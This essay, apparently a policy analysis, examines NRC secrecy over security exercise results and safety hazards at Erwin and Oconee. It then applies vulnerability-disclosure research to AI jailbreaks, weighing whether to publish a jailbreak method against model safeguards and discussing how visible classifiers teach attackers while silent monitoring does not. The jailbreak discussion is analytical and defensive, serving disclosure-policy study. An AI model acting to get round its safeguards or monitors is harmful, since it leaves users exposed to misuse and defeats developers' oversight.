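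The totals do allow a rough estimate of the chance that a particular plant failed an exercise. The 2025 exercises took place at 17 power plants and one fuel plant. Fuel plants don't receive colour ratings, so the two ineffective exercises, both rated Green, must have taken place at one or two of the power plants. A resident who knew only that the local plant was among the 17 could put the chance that it had failed an exercise at between 6% and 12%. But the report doesn't list the 17 plants. It does mention that River Bend, in Louisiana, couldn't complete its inspection until early 2026, so residents there can tell that the 2025 totals don't include their plant's result.

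The totals also don't show whether any plant failed more than once. The eight ineffective exercises could have happened at eight plants or at far fewer, and a plant that failed twice would give its neighbours more cause for concern than one that failed once. Congress can identify repeated failures from the non-public enclosures if someone on its committees compares them from year to year.

### The 2008 criticism

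The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) is an independent non-profit that investigates misconduct in the federal government. In its comments on the NRC's openness policy, POGO (2008) called the annual report and the cover letters "meaningless to the public", chiefly because the report didn't name plants. It asked what people in Westchester County, New York, could learn from the report about Indian Point, the nuclear plant near their homes.

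POGO also doubted the totals. The annual report for 2007 listed only five findings from security inspections, but a POGO staff member had attended more than 50 mock attacks at nuclear weapons sites and seen failures at most of them. POGO argued that the NRC's exercises were too easy. Plants had six to eight months' notice and could choose which guards took part, and the guards knew to within two or three hours when the attack would come. The comparison is imperfect because weapons sites must defend against stronger attackers. But outsiders had no way to tell whether the low number of findings at power plants was due to good guards or easy tests.

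The NRC now meets one of POGO's complaints by publishing the number of exercises and their outcomes. It still doesn't name the plants that fail. POGO proposed that after a failed exercise the NRC should publish eight things, without revealing current vulnerabilities:

- the result
- any other failures
- why the failures happened
- when they happened
- whether the attackers reached their targets
- what damage they could have done
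- any problems that other plants might share
- how the plant corrected the problems

These items carry different risks. Once a plant has corrected the weakness, the result and date of the test would help an attacker very little. The cause of the failure, or any problem shared with other plants, could reveal uncorrected weaknesses elsewhere. The NRC could publish the result and date soon after the repair, and withhold the cause and any shared problems until other plants had checked their own defences.

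POGO expected publicity to improve security across the industry because no company wants to be embarrassed. It reported that after film of sleeping guards at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania became public, another company told its staff to watch for inattentive guards "because we don't want a Peach Bottom here". This is only one example, and other companies could check for sleeping guards without learning anything about Peach Bottom's defences.

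In its background paper, the NRC describes a duty to balance public access, which lets people take part in its decisions, against the need to control information that adversaries could use. The risk of helping adversaries is a good reason to withhold the details of a weakness that hasn't been fixed, but a much weaker reason to withhold the name of a plant that failed an exercise two years ago and has since fixed the problem.

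### The changes of July 2026

On 1 July 2026 the NRC introduced a new inspection programme, in response to a 2024 law and a 2025 executive order that called for more efficient regulation. The changes don't relax the confidentiality rules. Under the NRC's *Security Inspection Program for Operating Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* (2026), staff must still mark and control reports that contain SGI or other sensitive information. In May the NRC (2026) decided that its guidance on rating cybersecurity weaknesses no longer needed to be restricted, so outsiders can learn how inspectors grade the most common type of security finding, but they still can't read the findings themselves.

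Other changes will probably leave the NRC with less to publish. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed a higher threshold for recording a finding. A security problem now has to actually affect the plant's ability to respond to an attack, or significantly compromise its control of access. A broken alarm that the guards depend on should still qualify, but a late test of a working alarm probably wouldn't. The staff expected fewer Green findings to appear in public reports, and acknowledged that outsiders might lose confidence in the programme's transparency. The commissioners approved the proposal in March in a *Staff Requirements* memorandum (2026).

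Plants must still correct the smaller problems. But the total for 2026 will combine findings made under two thresholds, and later totals could fall even if security stays the same. The NRC's staff reported that greater-than-Green findings of all kinds had been about 70% less frequent since 2015 than in the previous 15 years, and attributed part of the decline to earlier changes in the security thresholds. Congress may also learn less, because the non-public enclosure describes only problems that inspectors recorded as findings.

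Under the commissioners' *Staff Requirements* (2026) of 26 January, a White finding no longer counts towards a plant's overall rating if the plant identified the problem itself. The public learns of greater-than-Green security findings from the table of those ratings, so a White security weakness that a plant found first might no longer appear there, though the memorandum doesn't specify what the table will show.

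The mock attacks will change the most. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed that the agency stop rating exercises as effective or ineffective and stop treating a failed exercise as a finding by itself. The staff argued that the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over the scenarios. They also noted that the annual report would need a new format because the NRC would no longer formally determine outcomes. The commissioners approved the new approach on 2 April in *Staff Requirements* (2026). Future reports will therefore probably omit the exercise results shown in the table above, which are the public's only regular count of how often guards fail.

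Plants may now also help write the attack scenarios, subject to the NRC's approval. After 2028, the NRC plans to observe a single exercise that the plant runs itself. Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety specialist quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, called the replacement "a stage-managed event". The NRC's staff had warned that giving plants a greater role could raise concerns about independence and conflicts of interest. Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether those concerns are justified if the NRC no longer publishes results comparable with those from earlier years.

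## Has nuclear secrecy hidden safety problems?

The NRC's confidentiality rules exist to protect security, but at least twice since 2001 the agency has also withheld information about safety hazards. It kept secret an accident at a fuel plant in Erwin, Tennessee, that could have killed a worker. It also withheld much of what its staff wrote about the risk of a dam failing upstream of the Oconee power plant in South Carolina. The NRC knew about both hazards, but most people living nearby did not, nor did others who might have questioned how well the agency was handling them.

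### The spill at Erwin

Nuclear Fuel Services, a private company, has supplied fuel for the US Navy's reactors since the 1960s. Its Erwin plant also dilutes surplus weapons uranium for civilian power plants. Both jobs involve high-enriched uranium, which can start a chain reaction by itself if enough of it collects in a compact shape. Engineers call this a criticality accident, and the burst of radiation can kill anyone nearby.

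The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* for fiscal year 2006 describes a leak of high-enriched uranium solution on 6 March 2006. Workers preparing to move an unused glovebox, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its sides, opened and drained the filters inside it but didn't reseal the system tightly. When the plant next sent uranium solution through the line, about 35 litres leaked into the glovebox, and solution then ran through its drains onto the floor. Workers had reported yellowish liquid in the glovebox several times before, but supervisors assumed it was natural uranium left over from testing. A supervisor discovered the leak after seeing yellow liquid run under a door into a hallway, according to *Tenn. Nuke Accident Hidden From Public*, an Associated Press report published by CBS News.

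No chain reaction occurred, but the solution could have collected in a dangerous shape in the glovebox or in an elevator pit. The NRC concluded that in different circumstances the plant would have been moving more than enough solution for a criticality accident in either place. In such an accident, at least one worker would probably have received a dose high enough to cause acute illness or death. *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (Wald, 2007) reported that the spill closed the plant for seven months. The company removed the glovebox and filled the pit with concrete, and the NRC carried out three reviews before it let that part of the plant restart.

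### A secret policy

The public heard nothing at the time because of a policy the NRC had adopted in August 2004. Klein (2007), the agency's chairman, explained its origin in written answers to Congress. In May 2004 the Office of Naval Reactors, the part of the Energy Department that works on the Navy's reactors, sent the NRC a classified letter about two plants that handled high-enriched uranium, one at Erwin and one belonging to BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia. The office gave specific examples of how documents in the NRC's public library could create security risks. Joe Barton (2007), the senior Republican on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the worry was that the documents could weaken the Erwin plant's security if someone put them together.

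That was a reasonable concern, but the NRC's response went well beyond it. The agency told its staff to mark all future correspondence with the two companies about naval work "Official Use Only", a label for unclassified documents withheld from the public. It also removed 1,740 older documents from its public library.

The NRC put the same label on the policy. Klein said this was because the policy paper referred to the classified request, included a private letter to the Energy Department and described the collections from which staff would remove sensitive documents. These are good reasons to redact parts of the paper, but they don't explain why the NRC kept the policy's existence from the public.

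The spill happened on the civilian side of the plant, where the company was diluting weapons uranium for the Tennessee Valley Authority. Klein explained that the NRC had withheld the records anyway because they described how the plant handled high-enriched uranium inside its high-security area. Such a description might well help a thief, but the account the NRC eventually published covers the cause, volume, danger and repair, so the agency could evidently describe the accident without revealing anything it considered sensitive.

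Some officials outside the NRC did learn of the spill early. The table draws on Klein's answers and the NRC's later announcements.

| Date | Who learned | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks after 6 March 2006 | The mayor of Erwin | Conversations with the NRC's resident inspector |
| 9 June 2006 | Tennessee's Division of Radiological Health | The inspection team's report |
| 21 February 2007 | The company | An NRC order to improve its safety practices |
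| April 2007 | Congress and the public | A short description in the annual report |
| 19 July 2007 | The public | The order, and a redacted transcript of a closed meeting about the plant |

Facing South's *NRC public disclosure policy change* (2007) claimed that the policy had kept information even from local emergency and public health officials. Klein's answers only partly contradict this, since he named a state agency and a mayor but no local emergency service. Congress, which oversees the NRC, waited 13 months, as did the public.

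### A right to a hearing that nobody could use

The secrecy also kept people from using a legal right. Under section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act, people affected by a change to a nuclear licence can request a hearing. The order of February 2007 changed the terms of the company's licence and gave anyone adversely affected 20 days to request one. But the NRC had stamped the order "Official Use Only", so those people couldn't read it, and nobody requested a hearing.

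This wasn't the only such case. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce counted 45 licence amendments that the NRC had withheld under the policy (*Dingell, Stupak Applaud NRC for Eliminating Blanket Secrecy Policy at NRC-licensed Fuel*, 2007). Klein conceded that the agency "did not explicitly address these issues" when it adopted the policy. The staff were thinking about what an attacker might read and overlooked the legal uses of the same documents. Nobody seems to have set out to block hearings.

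The NRC published the order in full on 30 July 2007 because, according to its *Nuclear Fuel Services, Inc.; Notice of Publication of Confirmatory Order* (2007), the order "does not identify current security issues". The agency then received six requests for a hearing. These requests show that secrecy had kept people with something to say about the order from speaking up, though they don't show that the order was inadequate.

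Secrecy also let the NRC avoid an argument about its leniency. The agency put the leak in its second most serious category of violation but didn't fine the company. A spokesman argued that lasting improvements were better than a fine "every time something goes wrong". That may be right, but the order revealed that the leak was one of nine violations or test failures at the plant since 2005. Had that record been public while the NRC was still deciding, critics could have used it to argue for a penalty.

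### How the spill came out

The NRC has to report to Congress each year on events it considers significant for public health or safety. The spill was one of three such events in the 2006 fiscal year at facilities the agency regulated directly. The secrecy policy would have let the agency describe the accident without naming the plant. Wald credits Gregory Jaczko, one of the five commissioners, with preventing this. In a memo that became public, Jaczko named the company and pointed out that an informed reader could work out its identity from other public documents. The commissioners then took a special vote to name the plant in the report.

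The Associated Press noticed the brief entry and in May 2007 revealed that the policy existed. On 30 May the commissioners met the company in private. All five attended, according to the transcript, published as NRC's *Discussion of Security Issues* (2007). Some were plainly uncomfortable with the policy. Edward McGaffigan said that keeping security information from terrorists was "entirely separate" from dealing with an event that could have killed a worker. Jeffrey Merrifield asked why the label covered the NRC's own actions, such as its meetings with managers and extra oversight of the plant. He said he didn't think it was "a national secret" that the company supplied the Navy, in an exchange reproduced in Facing South's *More revelations about Nuclear Fuel Services Inc* (2007). Luis Reyes, the agency's senior staff official, agreed that "the pendulum maybe swung too far".

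On 22 June the commissioners told the NRC staff to reconsider the criteria for withholding information. Congress had already begun to press the agency. Committee staff had asked for a briefing on the spill and had a follow-up discussion with the NRC on 20 June. On 3 July the committee's chairman, John Dingell, and the chairman of its oversight subcommittee, Bart Stupak, both Democrats, sent the NRC a public rebuke. Wald reports that they complained that the agency had removed "hundreds of otherwise innocuous documents" from public view. They also said that the puddle had come within four feet of the elevator pit, which the annual report had not mentioned. They thought the NRC's account suggested that only luck had prevented a criticality accident.

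Barton and his fellow Republican Ed Whitfield wrote separate letters on the same day. Both accepted that the NRC should withhold sensitive security information, but objected that it had also withheld a great deal of other information.

The commissioners overturned the policy on 31 August 2007. The NRC (2007) announced that staff would review about 1,900 documents produced since January 2004 and publish those that recorded its oversight, including inspection reports, event reports and enforcement actions. Staff would redact sensitive passages instead of withholding whole documents, and expected to finish in May 2008. The Knoxville News Sentinel, as relayed by Facing South, put the number of withheld documents at more than 12,000 and found that the NRC had applied the policy to more facilities than it had previously disclosed.

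### Withholding by label

At Erwin, the NRC decided what to withhold mainly by the company a document concerned and the kind of work it described, so no one had to judge whether a particular page would help an attacker. This made the policy easy to apply, but it also put an accident report in the same category as a description of the plant's defences. The February order shows how overbroad the label was, since the NRC eventually released the order without redactions.

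The secrecy of the policy made the mistake harder to correct. A resident who knew about the policy could have asked the NRC, or a court, whether a given document needed protection, but until May 2007 residents had no reason to suspect the policy existed.

California's blanket exemption for critical safety incident reports has a milder version of the same weakness, but the exemption is in a public statute, so anyone can read it and argue for changing it.

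### The dam above Oconee

The NRC published some Oconee documents in redacted form rather than applying a blanket policy, and the dispute is over what it chose to remove.

Oconee has three reactors and lies about 11 miles downstream of the Jocassee Dam. Lochbaum (2012) explains the danger of a flood in *Is NRC Hiding an American Fukushima?*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists. A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, and the pumps need electricity. If Oconee lost its normal supply, it would rely on equipment in a building called the standby shutdown facility, which a five-foot wall protected from floods. Lochbaum wrote that the plant's owner, Duke Energy, had known since at least 1992 that the wall was too low to protect this equipment if the dam failed. He estimated that the reactors could then melt within about 10 hours and the containment buildings could fail within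 60.

Dams built like Jocassee fail at a rate of about 2.8 in 10,000 per year, or roughly 1 in 180 over the 20 years that Oconee then had left on its licence. The probability of such a flood depends on whether this rate applies to Jocassee, because an unusually strong dam would fail less often.

Lawrence Criscione, a risk engineer at the NRC, read the agency's internal documents on the dam after a colleague, Richard Perkins, raised concerns about them. On 18 September 2012 he wrote to the NRC's chairman, with copies to congressional staff. Criscione (2012), in *Inadequately Sized Flood Wall at Oconee Nuclear Station Could Lead to Fukushima*, drew these conclusions from the documents:

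- the risk of core damage was about 1 in 10,000 per year, ten times that of similar American reactors
- the risk of a release that would give the public a significant dose was 500 times higher than at similar plants
- Duke had taken interim measures, but they didn't bring the risk close to that of a typical plant
- the deadline for adequate flood protection had slipped from November 2011 to 2016, although the NRC had known of the danger since 2006

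Criscione acknowledged that he hadn't worked on the problem and had made only a "cursory review" of the files, and he invited the responsible staff to correct him. His figures are therefore one engineer's reading of NRC documents, not an official finding. But the delay mattered whatever the exact risk was. Residents who knew about the original deadline could have asked why the agency moved it back by years when flooding had already disabled the cooling systems of three reactors in the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan.

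### What the NRC withheld, and on what ground

Perkins was the main author of an NRC study of flooding hazards at nuclear plants. He alleged in a letter to the agency's Inspector General that the NRC had improperly withheld information from the public about the danger. The Huffington Post reported on the letter on 14 September 2012. Criscione supported him. Most of the documents on the dam were labelled "Security-Related Information", but those Criscione had read dealt with natural events and flaws in the dam's design or construction, and didn't mention terrorism, sabotage or any other deliberate attack.

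In February 2013 Criscione used the Freedom of Information Act to request the NRC's communication plan for an inquiry about flooding at the plant. The agency withheld part of it under Exemption 7(F), which covers records compiled for law enforcement if their disclosure could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life or physical safety. Criscione appealed, arguing that the plan had not been compiled for law enforcement and that the hazard had nothing specifically to do with terrorism.

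In April the NRC (2013) released a little more of the plan but upheld the remaining redactions. It reasoned that the withheld passages might help terrorists or saboteurs, and that Congress had broadened the exemption in 1986. It also cited court decisions, including a 2003 case in Utah over maps of areas that would flood if dams broke.

The precedent gave the NRC a respectable legal argument, at least for maps and similar details. But the agency didn't explain what law enforcement purpose the communication plan had served, which was half of Criscione's objection. The NRC also didn't have to meet the stricter test for Safeguards Information, because "security-related" was a looser category that could cover a safety hazard.

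In November 2024, NRC staff also redacted Criscione's email because it might contain critical electric infrastructure information, a category that federal energy regulators use. They removed the parts where he said how soon the reactors could melt and the containment buildings could fail. Lochbaum had published estimates of both times the day after Criscione sent the email, so the redaction probably keeps little from a determined attacker.

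### When an attacker could cause the same accident

The NRC reasoned at Oconee that an attacker might do deliberately what a flood or a construction flaw could do by accident. But the same is true of most serious hazards at a nuclear plant. A saboteur could disable emergency diesel generators, yet the NRC publishes reports on generator failures. If the possibility of sabotage were enough to make a hazard secret, the agency would have to withhold many of its most important safety reports.

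The NRC had a better argument for treating the dam differently. Guards at the plant can protect its generators, but the dam is miles away. The plant would also remain vulnerable to flooding until Duke built better defences. An attacker who knew how much damage a breach would do might choose this dam over others.

Criscione answered that withholding information doesn't protect a dam. If officials believed that someone might attack it, they should have arranged to guard it within months, and he accepted that they should do this in secret. But he said better flood defences would be needed even if there were no attacker. He was surely right about that, because even if secrecy might have made an attack slightly less likely, it couldn't reduce the risk of the dam failing in an earthquake or a storm.

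His argument doesn't settle what the NRC should have published. Anyone with a map could see that the dam stood upstream of the plant. Residents had good reason to want to know that the flood wall might be too low, how likely the NRC thought the dam was to fail, and when Duke had to finish the work. An attacker would gain little from the deadline and more from detailed flood maps. How soon the reactors would melt down after a breach is a harder case, because emergency planners could use it to work out how long they would have, and an attacker could use it to judge what a breach could achieve.

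AI developers could confuse safety and security in the same way. Suppose a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice in long conversations, without anyone trying to trick it. Because a malicious user could provoke the same failure on purpose, the developer could call it a security weakness and keep it confidential, although patients who rely on the model would still need a warning.

### An unconfirmed claim about Homeland Security

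Lochbaum also reported that the Department of Homeland Security had reviewed the flooding study and told the NRC that nothing in it needed redaction for security reasons. That would seriously weaken the NRC's case for redacting it, since the department's main concern is terrorism, although saying redaction is unnecessary is slightly different from asking the NRC not to redact.

The evidence for the claim is thin. Lochbaum attributed his account to unnamed "reliable sources". In his email the day before, Criscione mentioned the department only as one that should help protect the dam. The NRC didn't refer to any such review when it rejected most of his appeal. The claim may be true, but it shouldn't carry much weight until someone produces the department's comments.

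### The NRC's reply on safety

Criscione later took his concerns about flooding to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that handles disclosures from government whistleblowers. He alleged that the NRC had failed to require proper protection against dam failures at Oconee and 18 other plants. The office asked the NRC to investigate, and the NRC found that it had acted appropriately, that the risks from dam failures were very small, and that all 19 plants were carrying out plans to limit the effects of floods.

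The law requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, which doesn't require eliminating every risk. After several detailed assessments, the agency concluded that Oconee's existing flood barrier met this standard. It had also lowered its estimate of how high the barrier needed to be. Criscione and four people he identified as experts disputed the result, and he objected that the investigators hadn't interviewed four NRC employees he had suggested.

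In a letter to the president in September 2017, the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2017) called the NRC's findings "reasonable". It added that Criscione and the other experts had raised "serious concerns" and urged the NRC to consider them carefully, especially those about the height of the barrier. The office's press release, *Despite Safety Assurances, Whistleblower Concerns About Flood Risks at Nuclear Power Plants*, has a misleading subheading that says the NRC had found that 19 plants failed to protect against flooding, but the text below it correctly reports the opposite.

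The letter gives the NRC only moderate support on safety, because the office relied on the NRC's investigation of its own conduct. It doesn't address whether the redactions were justified. Even if the NRC was right that the risk was very small, residents couldn't check its reasoning in 2012. By 2017 they could at least follow the argument, because the office had published both the NRC's report and Criscione's comments.

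### Who broke the secrecy

Both hazards became public largely because people inside the NRC objected. Jaczko insisted on naming the Erwin plant, and Perkins and Criscione wrote to officials who could investigate. Journalists and congressional staff then forced the agency to respond. Outsiders would have struggled to start this process through the Freedom of Information Act. Criscione could request the communication plan by its title and library number, but a resident of South Carolina would probably not have known that it existed.

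Both cases are known only because insiders objected, so it is impossible to say how often the NRC has hidden safety problems. There may be other cases in which no one objected. These two may also have been unusual and attracted attention for that reason.

The cases also don't show that publicity would have led to faster repairs. The Erwin plant fixed the causes of its spill while the public knew nothing about it. At Oconee, the deadline slipped while the documents were secret, but the NRC later took the view that a lower barrier was enough, so it is hard to know how much the delay reduced safety.

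Neither case is evidence against withholding a plant's patrol schedule or the position of a broken alarm. The critics in Congress wanted the NRC to keep protecting such information, and the NRC's remedy in 2007 was to redact documents individually. The NRC's *Expectations for FCSS Staff on Official Use Only Policy* (2007) then gave guidance on how the label applies to hearing rights. The public can now read about safety violations at Erwin again. The WISE Uranium Project, which collects records on the uranium industry, lists an NRC inspection report on the plant from April 2026.

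## Does publishing a weakness help attackers more than defenders?

The NRC's 2004 test for withholding security information is only whether terrorists might find it useful. But the people who have to repair a weakness may also need the information, and so may people who have the same weakness without knowing it. Whether publication does more harm than good depends on whether it helps attackers or defenders more. Researchers have studied that question mostly in software, and the answer may differ for AI.

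### When secrecy protects a system

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the American law professor Peter Swire (2004) sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. He argues that two seemingly contradictory slogans are each right in some conditions: "there is no security through obscurity", which is popular among computer-security specialists, and "loose lips sink ships", from the Second World War.

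| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

A nuclear plant's patrol schedule is a military case, since the guards already have it and hardly anyone else needs it. The model number of a faulty relay is an open-source case, because engineers at other plants can use it to check their own relays and a saboteur learns little from it. The jailbreak method in Report J fits best under information sharing, because both attackers and a rival developer whose model has the same flaw would gain a lot from it.

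Swire also explains why secrecy tends to fail for computers. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser who comes down the path, but his friends see him fall and walk around it. Secrecy works best against a first attack and loses its value when attackers can easily try again, learn from each attempt and share what they learned, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software.

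Public AI models are exposed in the same way. Anyone with an account can keep trying, and a failed attempt usually leads only to a refusal. An intruder who wants a company's model weights can't practise so freely, because a failed attempt may alert the company. Secrecy about the gap in Report W should therefore last longer than secrecy about the jailbreak in Report J.

*Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the security blog Shostack + Friends, highlights how much an attacker learns from each attack, one of the variables in Swire's model. Intruders learn where a pit is when somebody falls in, but they can walk past a hidden camera many times without noticing. AI developers face a similar choice. When a classifier visibly blocks a request, the attacker learns to try something else. The attacker learns nothing from silent monitoring, but it also doesn't stop the model from answering.

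### Why AI may differ from software

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it to mass-produce fake text. OpenAI called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that such arguments may not carry over to AI, because disclosure works unusually well in software.

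Shevlane and Dafoe ask how publication would change what each side can do. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill to use it. Publication therefore most helps attackers who can apply a discovery but couldn't have made it, a group they place in the "Goldilocks zone". When a published method is ready to use, the zone includes people with almost no skill.

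Publishing a weakness helps defenders if they didn't already know about it and if publication brings in more people to work on it. It also requires a good solution that can reach everyone who is exposed. Software flaws usually meet both of these last conditions, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

Weaknesses in mechanical locks can be slow to fix. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which had to be done building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although publishing such a finding was normal in computer security.

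Shevlane and Dafoe expect many misuses of AI to resemble the locks. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, and nobody can patch that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

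That conclusion doesn't transfer directly to degraded safeguards. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about research that gives people new abilities that society has to adapt to. A jailbreak is a flaw in a product, and a developer that runs the model on its own machines can change a classifier once and protect every user immediately. In that respect a jailbreak is easier to deal with than a software flaw, which stays open on every computer whose owner hasn't installed the update.

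But Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether a weakness is built into the fundamentals of a system. Jailbreaks exploit a weakness of this kind, which is hard to fix fully because the dangerous knowledge stays inside the model. A developer can block one way of reaching it while others remain. Developers can deliver a fix to everyone very quickly, but it is less likely than a software patch to be complete.

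### An invented example

Suppose attackers misuse a flaw *a* times a day, and the developer needs *T* days to fix it. The harm, measured by the number of misuses before the fix, is *a* × *T*. Publishing the flaw tends to increase *a*, because more people learn how to exploit it. It may also reduce *T*, if it puts pressure on the developer or brings in people who can help.

| Situation | Secrecy | Publication | Less harmful |
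|---|---|---|---|
| Few attackers know the flaw, and publicity speeds the fix | 1 × 60 = 60 | 10 × 10 = 100 | Secrecy |
| Attackers already use it often, and publicity speeds the fix | 4 × 60 = 240 | 10 × 10 = 100 | Publication |
| Few attackers know the flaw, and publicity doesn't speed the fix | 1 × 60 = 60 | 10 × 60 = 600 | Secrecy |
| Attackers already use it often, and publicity doesn't speed the fix | 4 × 60 = 240 | 10 × 60 = 600 | Secrecy |

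Publishing a weakness reduces total harm only if it speeds up the fix by a larger factor than it increases the rate of misuse. In this example, publication makes the fix six times faster. That reduces harm if misuse rises from 4 cases a day to 10, a factor of 2.5, but not if it rises tenfold, from 1 case a day to 10. If publicity can't speed up the fix, publishing the details only adds harm.

The right choice between secrecy and publication depends heavily on how often attackers already use the flaw, which the developer may not know. The two policies do equal harm at about 1.7 secret misuses a day. If there were two a day and the developer detected only one, it would choose secrecy even though publication would do less harm. Developers also have a reason to assume nobody else has found the flaw, since that assumption spares them the embarrassment of publishing it.

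The formula treats every misuse as equally serious, which is reasonable for spam but a poor guide for biological weapons, where one success by a capable group could do more harm than thousands of attempts by people who couldn't act on the answers. The main consideration in publishing a flaw that could help someone build such weapons is whether the report would reach a dangerous group that didn't already have the method.

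### What the software studies found

Economists have measured both parts of the formula for software. One part is *T*, the time a vendor takes to release a patch. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

If that likelihood stays constant, the average wait falls to about 40% of what it was, so a fix that would have taken 60 days in secret would take about 24. With 10 misuses a day after publication, the invented example then has 240 misuses in total. Secrecy is much better if attackers misuse the secret flaw once a day, and the two policies tie at four times a day. Under the estimate by Arora and colleagues, publicity does speed up vendors' fixes, but by much less than the sixfold improvement in the table.

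Even the effect of publicity on patching speed is uncertain. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted the study's data, which cover 2001 to 2003, and found that the unadjusted curves didn't support the popular belief that public flaws get patched sooner. The plot doesn't settle the question, because public and private flaws may differ in other ways. If researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first, private flaws will have shorter repair times even if publicity would speed up any particular repair. A statistical model can adjust for severity, but only as far as the data record it.

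A patch also does nothing until somebody installs it. Kenna Security, which sold tools for managing software flaws, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analysed 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. They found that releasing working attack code before a patch gave criminals a head start without making companies feel an urgent need to fix the problem, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. This doesn't necessarily contradict Arora and colleagues, because publicity could make a vendor write a patch sooner without making its customers install it. Publishing attack code is also a more extreme step than describing a flaw.

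Mitra and Ransbotham (2012), in *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks*, compared attacks on flaws under full disclosure, which makes the details public at once, with attacks on flaws under limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster, increased the risk of a first attack after a flaw was reported, and increased the share of possible targets that attackers reached.

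But the attacks also stopped earlier, according to *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2016), an article for a general audience. The total volume of attacks was about the same under both policies. In the formula, full disclosure increased *a* and reduced *T*, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

The same number of attacks can do different amounts of harm. More defenders are likely to be unprepared for early attacks, and attempts spread across many organisations may do more damage than the same number against a few. Still, full disclosure didn't reduce attacks overall, as its supporters might have hoped, or cause the large, lasting increase its opponents might have feared.

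The threat of publication may speed up a repair without giving attackers anything. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* presents an economic model in which a public body can influence a vendor by adjusting the time the vendor gets before publication. The deadline affects the quality of the patch as well as its speed, so a very short one could produce a hasty repair. Arora and colleagues measured what happened after publication, so their figure doesn't show how much of the benefit a deadline alone could achieve.

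All these findings concern software, and the data on patches are more than 20 years old. The findings are good evidence that publication can affect both misuse and repair times, but much weaker evidence of how large either effect would be for AI safeguards.

### What this means for a jailbreak

The AI evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mainly about whether attackers would find a jailbreak anyway, and the answer depends on how strong the safeguard is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that simple public techniques jailbroke two frontier models, and an attacker targeting those models hardly needs Report J. But Anthropic's newer classifiers withstood long red-teaming, so a complete method against them would greatly help an attacker who couldn't do that much work.

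As safeguards improve, publishing a method for breaking them becomes more dangerous, because attackers are less likely to have it already. A developer can't consistently claim that its safeguards are very hard to break and that a published break would teach attackers nothing. A developer whose model fails against well-known techniques has a weak case for secrecy.

This evidence shows how hard jailbreaks are to find, but not how much misuse rises after somebody publishes one. A developer would need to know the size of that increase to use the formula for Report J.

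Developers can sometimes fix a jailbreak quickly. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within the 18 days that the government's order suspended Claude Fable 5. But that jailbreak was narrow, and an order that takes a product off the market is a far stronger incentive than bad publicity, so the case is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a critical article.

Partial fixes weaken the case for publication. In the invented example where attackers already misuse a flaw four times a day, suppose the developer's fix stops only 80% of misuse. After publication, attackers misuse the flaw 10 times a day for 10 days, then twice a day. Under secrecy, they misuse it four times a day for 60 days, then 0.8 times a day. By day 60, publication has led to fewer misuses, 200 against 240. The totals are equal by about day 93, and after that publication's total is higher by a growing margin. A developer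 could change this result by improving the fix, and attackers might lose interest in a method that usually fails. But when a fix is partial, a calculation that stops on the day of the fix will make publication look better than it is.

Report J may also describe a flaw in other companies' models, which is a good reason to share the information somehow. If a rival never hears about the flaw, its own *T* never ends. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the reporting tool of that name, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations. But recipients don't pass reports on by default, so a person who finds a flaw in many models has to report it to each developer separately.

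Publication would reach all those developers at once, but it would also reach attackers. In Swire's model, disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them and nobody can contact them without also informing attackers. This is often true of software, since millions of people may run the same program. It is mostly not true of frontier AI, because perhaps a dozen developers could use the method in Report J to repair a model, and they would be easy to find. Warning each of them privately would give defenders most of the benefit of publication without informing attackers.

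Independent researchers are the main exception. They could use the method to check whether a fix works or to invent a better one, but nobody has a complete list of people who might help. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, a study of when governments should release information that terrorists could use, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) explain that selective sharing requires officials to know which experts to ask and what those experts need. They describe two researchers who used public data to show that terrorists could get past the American border fingerprint system by degrading their fingerprints. The researchers also found a remedy, which was to take prints from more fingers when a person's prints were poor. The system's managers had never considered the problem, so they wouldn't have known to ask.

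The comparison supports giving outside researchers access to models and general information about safeguards. It gives less support to publishing a particular jailbreak that still works, because the developer already knows about it and can choose people to help fix it.

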